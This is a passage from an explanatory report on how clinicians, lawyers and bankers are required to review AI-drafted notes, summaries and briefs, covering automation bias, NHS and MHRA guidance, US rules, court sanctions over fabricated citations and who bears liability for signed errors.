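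The closest evidence is the breast-screening experiment in Sánchez's review, where readers with AI prompts found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. Reviewers of notes might relax in the same way when software reports no problems. But suggestions can also encourage people to look harder, as may have happened in the *CARE* pilot.

A rough calculation shows how careless reviewers would have to become to cancel the benefit. Suppose a hospital uses the first method, which catches 24.6% of omissions, and the reviewer corrects every omission it flags. If the reviewer would catch a third of omissions without the method, the hospital would be worse off only if the reviewer caught fewer than 12% of those in the unflagged notes. For a reviewer who would catch half without it, the threshold is 34%.

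If the check reduced detection on unflagged notes by about 45%, as the prompts did in the breast-screening experiment, the first reviewer would catch 18% of the omissions in those notes instead of 33%, and the second would catch 27% instead of 50%. With the software's help, the first would catch 38% of all omissions, up from 33%, and the second would catch 45%, down from 50%. Trusting a check too much therefore reduces detection most for careful reviewers. Either reviewer might also miss more wrong doses and invented findings, which this method was not designed to catch.

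It may help if doctors finish their own review before the software shows its result. A clean result then can't make that review less careful, unless doctors start to rely on the check that follows. The message should also state what the software checked, as in "38 facts from the transcript checked; additions not checked", instead of "no problems found". To measure how a clean result affects reviewers, a hospital could plant errors in drafts and show the result to only half of the reviewers, chosen at random.

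## Who answers for a signed error, and what review do the rules require?

In medicine and law, the person who signs an AI draft usually answers for its errors. Most rules require a review but don't specify which source to open or how much of the draft to compare with it, so a doctor who only reads the draft through could plausibly claim to have complied. US bank regulators have mostly let banks decide how to check drafts.

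### What clinicians in England have to check

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* gives some of the most detailed instructions. It makes the clinician who uses a scribe responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. The clinician must check every note soon enough, and with enough time, for a "meaningful review". Any errors must be corrected before the note is saved. The guidance doesn't specify whether to check the note against the recording, the transcript or the clinician's own memory. It suggests ending a letter with a line saying that a professional has reviewed the letter and takes responsibility for its content.

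Once a professional has signed the note as accurate, the hospital or practice may delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. There are good privacy reasons to delete them, because a recording captures far more than needs to go in the record. But if the clinician overlooked an invented drug, nobody can then check the note against its source, and a patient who disputes the error has to do so without that evidence, against a note a doctor has signed. A patient's request for their data pauses deletion, but only if it arrives before the recording and transcript are deleted.

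Hospitals have duties too. In July 2026, NHS England and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, wrote to the heads of NHS organisations. The letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), asks boards to ensure that staff are trained, that the organisation considers automation bias, and that contracts allow it to check performance, including when a supplier updates the underlying model. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also calls for continuing audits of notes, with monitoring data that the hospital collects independently of the manufacturer. Neither document requires a hospital to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

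### The dispute over a discharge-summary tool

Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used an AI tool to draft discharge summaries since August 2025. NHS England plans to offer it nationally through the Federated Data Platform, a shared data system for hospitals. In December 2025, HSJ's *FDP AI tool at centre of regulatory row* reported a dispute over whether the MHRA had classified the tool as a medical device. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of GPs then called for more evidence that it was safe and properly regulated, according to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026).

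The minutes of an April meeting, NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), record the programme team's answer that the tool was a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class. NHS England's own regulatory team had confirmed this in January 2025, and the programme had discussed it with the MHRA. Manufacturers certify most Class 1 products themselves, whereas higher classes need certification from an outside body. A BMA representative asked whether the classification was still appropriate and whether a general-purpose language model was suitable for discharge documents at all.

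The trust replied that clinicians review and sign every summary. It also reported time savings of 30–40%, better summaries and no safety problems in its audits after discharge. These are the trust's own results. One reassuring feature of the design is that the AI doesn't write the account of medication changes or the advice on when to seek help, so clinicians have to write both. Medication was the worst section in Deschepper's study of GPT-4o summaries.

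A member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, which advises on the use of patient data, worried that doctors would check drafts less carefully as they got used to the tool. The programme team plans to audit samples and add controls where review times or editing patterns look unsafe. These checks should identify a doctor who signs after four seconds, but are less likely to identify one who spends two minutes on the draft, rewords a sentence and misses the wrong date. Some physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation made a similar mistake, editing faulty replies without removing the error.

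On 29 July 2026, the MHRA set out its position in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, with nine examples. One is a product that drafts a discharge summary from a patient's record for a clinician to review and edit. The MHRA does not consider this a medical device. The example closely resembles the Chelsea and Westminster tool, which EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool* had described that spring as a Class I device. However, the MHRA doesn't rule on particular products in the guidance.

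All five of the MHRA's examples of non-devices include review by a clinician, but a product that suggests diagnoses is a device even if a clinician reviews them. The guidance is written as if this review works, and it doesn't address how many errors reviewers catch.

### Did the MHRA's decision remove much protection?

The Royal College of Physicians thinks the MHRA's decision will leave individual clinicians and trusts with more of the responsibility for inaccurate notes. The College's *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* points out that suppliers previously needed Class I registration to join the NHS list of scribes. It also warns that similar products may have different legal status because of how companies market them. The MHRA's own examples confirm this. A scribe that summarises consultations is not a device, but an identical one is if its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and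 treatment planning". BMJ's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that doctors now have to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

However, Class I status did not guarantee much scrutiny. TORTUS AI, which sells an AI scribe, says in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) that no approved body oversees how makers of self-certified Class I devices monitor their products after sale. It adds that finding hallucinations and other faulty output "largely relies on compulsory user review". This is a vendor's account, not MHRA policy, but the vendor had little reason to play down the oversight of its own product.

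Device makers must also report serious incidents to the MHRA and keep a system for monitoring their products. If a scribe falls outside the device rules, its supplier does not have these duties but must still meet an NHS clinical safety standard that covers all digital health products. The MHRA (2026) says its guidance does not change the law.

The law may change soon. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (September 2026) includes a chapter on responsibility across the health system. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*, which also reports new monitoring of AI medical devices throughout their use. That monitoring may not cover drafting tools unless the government extends it, because the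 MHRA has just decided that many of them aren't devices.

### Australia, the United States and California's exemption

Australia divides responsibility in much the same way. Ahpra, the agency that registers health practitioners, makes practitioners responsible for checking that the records an AI scribe creates are accurate and relevant. It also expects them to understand a tool well enough to use it safely. The country's device regulator generally does not regulate scribes that only transcribe or summarise, but it does regulate those that suggest diagnoses or treatments.

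In the US, the Federation of State Medical Boards advised its members in 2024 that physicians are responsible for how they use AI. Under the older CMS guidelines for hospitals, clicking "sign" may count as the required verification even if the author never opened the chart.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, goes further by giving review a legal benefit. If a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to a patient about clinical matters, the message must disclose this and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

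The exemption is reasonable if review works, since patients might learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every message. But the law sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read. If the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation had read their faulty replies and sent them to real patients in California, none of the replies would have needed a disclaimer, and the patients would have had less reason to question them.

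### Texas and the "one in 100,000" claim

A vendor's accuracy claims can affect how carefully people check its drafts. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' charts for at least four major hospitals in the state. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed either to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor support its claims. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

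The definition matters because the claimed rate could be per sentence or per summary. If it is per sentence and a summary has 30 sentences, one in 100,000 means one severe hallucination in about 3,300 summaries. If it is per summary, it means one in 100,000 summaries. Neither rate would include omissions. A hospital that believed the number might reasonably decide that its doctors needn't check much, so it seems fair to hold the vendor accountable for it, even if a doctor signs each summary.

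### Lawyers who sign without checking

Under Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) published in July 2024, lawyers who use language models remain responsible for their work, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on AI and train and supervise the people who use it. The opinion is advisory, and state bars and courts enforce their own rules.

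In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer first tests the tool on a smaller set, comparing its summaries with the contracts and finding them accurate. This is one of the few rules or opinions that describe a source check, but it doesn't specify how many summaries to check. If a lawyer checks 50 and finds no errors, the true share of faulty summaries could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, or 58 among 1,000 contracts. The test would also provide little evidence about contracts unlike the 50, such as leases with several amendments.

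Courts are stricter about citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. He had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it and run the result through other AI programs to check for errors, but he hadn't read it again before filing. The court held that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it, so the automated checks did not excuse him.

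Supervisors can also answer for errors that someone else introduced. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner at a large firm added ChatGPT's invented citations to two motions in an Alabama prison case. Two colleagues whose names were on the motions had not checked the citations. The federal judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish the firm, because it had warned its lawyers about AI in a written policy.

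Fake citations are a fairly easy test of these rules. In principle, the rule in *Noland* also covers a brief that cites a real decision but leaves out a condition, although a judge would probably find it harder to tell whether the lawyer was careless or read the decision differently.

### Banks write their own rules

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices under general banking law.

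The guidance excludes generative AI from its scope, so it contains no rules for checking a memo that a language model drafts. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, from a company's website, quotes a footnote that leaves banks to decide, through their own governance, on controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. A bank could require validators to trace every figure to the test output, or it could require only a signature.

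Commentators disagree about what the gap means. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still need to govern it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, from the same publication, concludes that bankers will have to sort out many of the problems themselves. It also cites a report that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps for claims involving generative AI. A bank that knew it was uninsured for such claims would have a strong financial reason to check its drafts.

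The regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, which would collect comments and impose no new rules. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes the plan as a sign that formal guidance would follow. In mid-June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and reported that regulators were privately questioning banks about AI. The regulators don't seem to have issued the request since.

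### What counts as a review

| Rule or guidance | Who checks | Against what | How thoroughly | Record of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England, on scribes | The clinician who uses the scribe | Not specified | Every note, with time for a "meaningful review" | A suggested line at the end of the letter |
| CMS, on hospital records | The author of the entry | Not specified | A specific action to verify accuracy | The author's signature or electronic equivalent |
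| California's AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider | Not specified | The provider must have "read and reviewed" the message | None required |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer, under managers' supervision | The contracts, in its example of testing a tool | Depends on the tool and task | None specified |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | The lawyer responsible for the filing | The cited decisions | Every citation | The signature on the filing |
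| US bank guidance of April 2026 | The bank decides | The bank decides | The bank decides | The bank decides |

Only the two legal rows specify a source. This may be because a citation refers to one decision, whereas the evidence for a discharge summary is spread across a whole chart. Medical rules could still require doctors to check drugs, doses and follow-up against the chart and leave the rest to their judgement.

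None of the rules requires a record of which passages the reviewer opened, though drafting software could collect one automatically. Such a record could show that a doctor had signed a medication list without opening the medication record, but it wouldn't prove that a reviewer had understood the passages they opened. Some doctors would no doubt object to the surveillance, especially if their employers used it to discipline them without giving them more time to review.

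### A fatal insulin dose from before language models

Hospitals outsourced the drafting of medical documents long before AI, with fatal results in one Alabama case. In March 2008, Thomas Hospital discharged Sharron Juno, who had diabetes, to a rehabilitation facility. Her doctor dictated the discharge summary, and the hospital's transcription company subcontracted the work to India. According to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, the transcript had three critical errors, including an insulin dose of 80 units instead of eight. Juno received the higher dose and died.

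AP's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) reports that the patient's family won a $140 million judgment against the hospital and three companies in December 2012. The hospital called the verdict excessive. The family's lawyer argued that the hospital had let its contractor use unqualified transcriptionists. According to the legal team's press release, PR Newswire's *Jury Holds Hospital & Transcription Company Responsible for Fatal Medication Error* (2012), the doctor didn't know that the work had gone abroad. *Transcription Outsourcing Leads to Woman's Death*, citing a local television station, reports that neither the doctor nor the rehabilitation facility was found at fault.

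The error was much like those in AI drafts. Some patients take 80 units of insulin, so the staff who received the summary could not tell from the number alone that it was wrong. The jury held responsible the organisations that chose and ran the drafting process.

A hospital that buys an AI scribe chooses a drafting process too. But a doctor who uses the scribe knows that software wrote the note and has instructions to check it, so a jury might be less sympathetic. One verdict from a state trial court also doesn't bind other courts.

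### Is it fair to blame the person who signs?

One argument for holding signatories responsible is that they know things the software vendor can't. The doctor was in the room, and may be the only person who can tell that a fluent note describes an examination that never happened. Signing is also the last chance to stop an error before someone acts on it, and doctors would have less reason to check the note if they could blame the software. Patients and clients benefit too from having a named person to hold to account.

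People who take this view still expect a lot from institutions. NHS England expects trusts to approve products, train staff and audit notes, and expects suppliers to document the safety of their software. At the April meeting, a representative of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, argued that it is riskier for clinicians to use unapproved AI tools than one the NHS controls. That is a good argument for providing an official tool, but it doesn't show that clinicians can reliably check its drafts.

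Critics think people can't reliably do what the rules ask. Physicians missed most of the errors in Biro and colleagues' simulation, and making them responsible for such errors may change who gets the blame without changing how many errors reach patients. The Royal College of Physicians wants continued oversight of scribes, proper evaluation of their benefits, and systems to detect harm. The BMA and the Royal College of GPs want better evidence before the discharge-summary tool spreads.

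The MHRA's own advice to manufacturers supports the critics. The regulator considers warnings the weakest way to reduce risk and tells manufacturers to try safer design and other protections first. An instruction to check every note is a lot like a warning. TORTUS describes a design measure in its case study, a filter that looks for hallucinations in the draft. After the company added it, the share of text passages that strayed beyond the product's intended purpose fell from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use. The company did its own testing, and some unsupported text still got through, but the filter's corrections leave fewer errors for tired doctors to catch.

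Both sides accept that the signatory must check. They disagree about whether a missed error is mainly a personal failing or a predictable result of the process, and the answer probably depends on the error. If a doctor signs a draft that gives a patient the wrong sex without reading it, blaming the doctor is reasonable. If most competent doctors would miss a condition missing from the draft in the time their employer gives them, punishing one of them is unlikely to prevent the next case. An English court might not find that doctor negligent either, because it would apply the standards of a responsible body of the doctor's colleagues, although it can still find a common practice unreasonable.

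The patient may have a claim in any case. NHS England describes liability for AI as "largely uncharted", but warns that a trust can have a duty of care that it can't pass on to anyone else. If no other party is clearly liable, or the supplier can't or won't pay, the trust may have to pay the claim and could then try to recover the money from the supplier. NHS trusts already pay most negligence claims against their hospital doctors. The doctor's greater personal risk is an investigation by an employer or professional regulator, which a contract with the supplier can't prevent.

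Vendors and institutions should answer for what only they can control. A vendor can compare corrections from thousands of notes and find that its scribe often gets the dose of one drug wrong, whereas each doctor might see the error once. An employer decides how many notes a doctor must sign an hour, and can plant errors in past cases to find out how many its reviewers miss. If it knows they miss two-thirds of the errors and changes nothing, it is hard to justify putting all the blame on whoever signed.

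Dividing responsibility this way requires evidence of who made the mistake. If a trust wants to recover money from a supplier over an invented drug, it must show that nobody mentioned the drug in the consultation. The recording would prove this, but the trust may have deleted it as soon as the doctor signed the note. Keeping recordings for longer would create privacy risks, so a trust might keep a random sample for audit, along with the recording of any consultation where a patient or member of staff reports an error. An error that nobody notices for a year would still be hard to trace.
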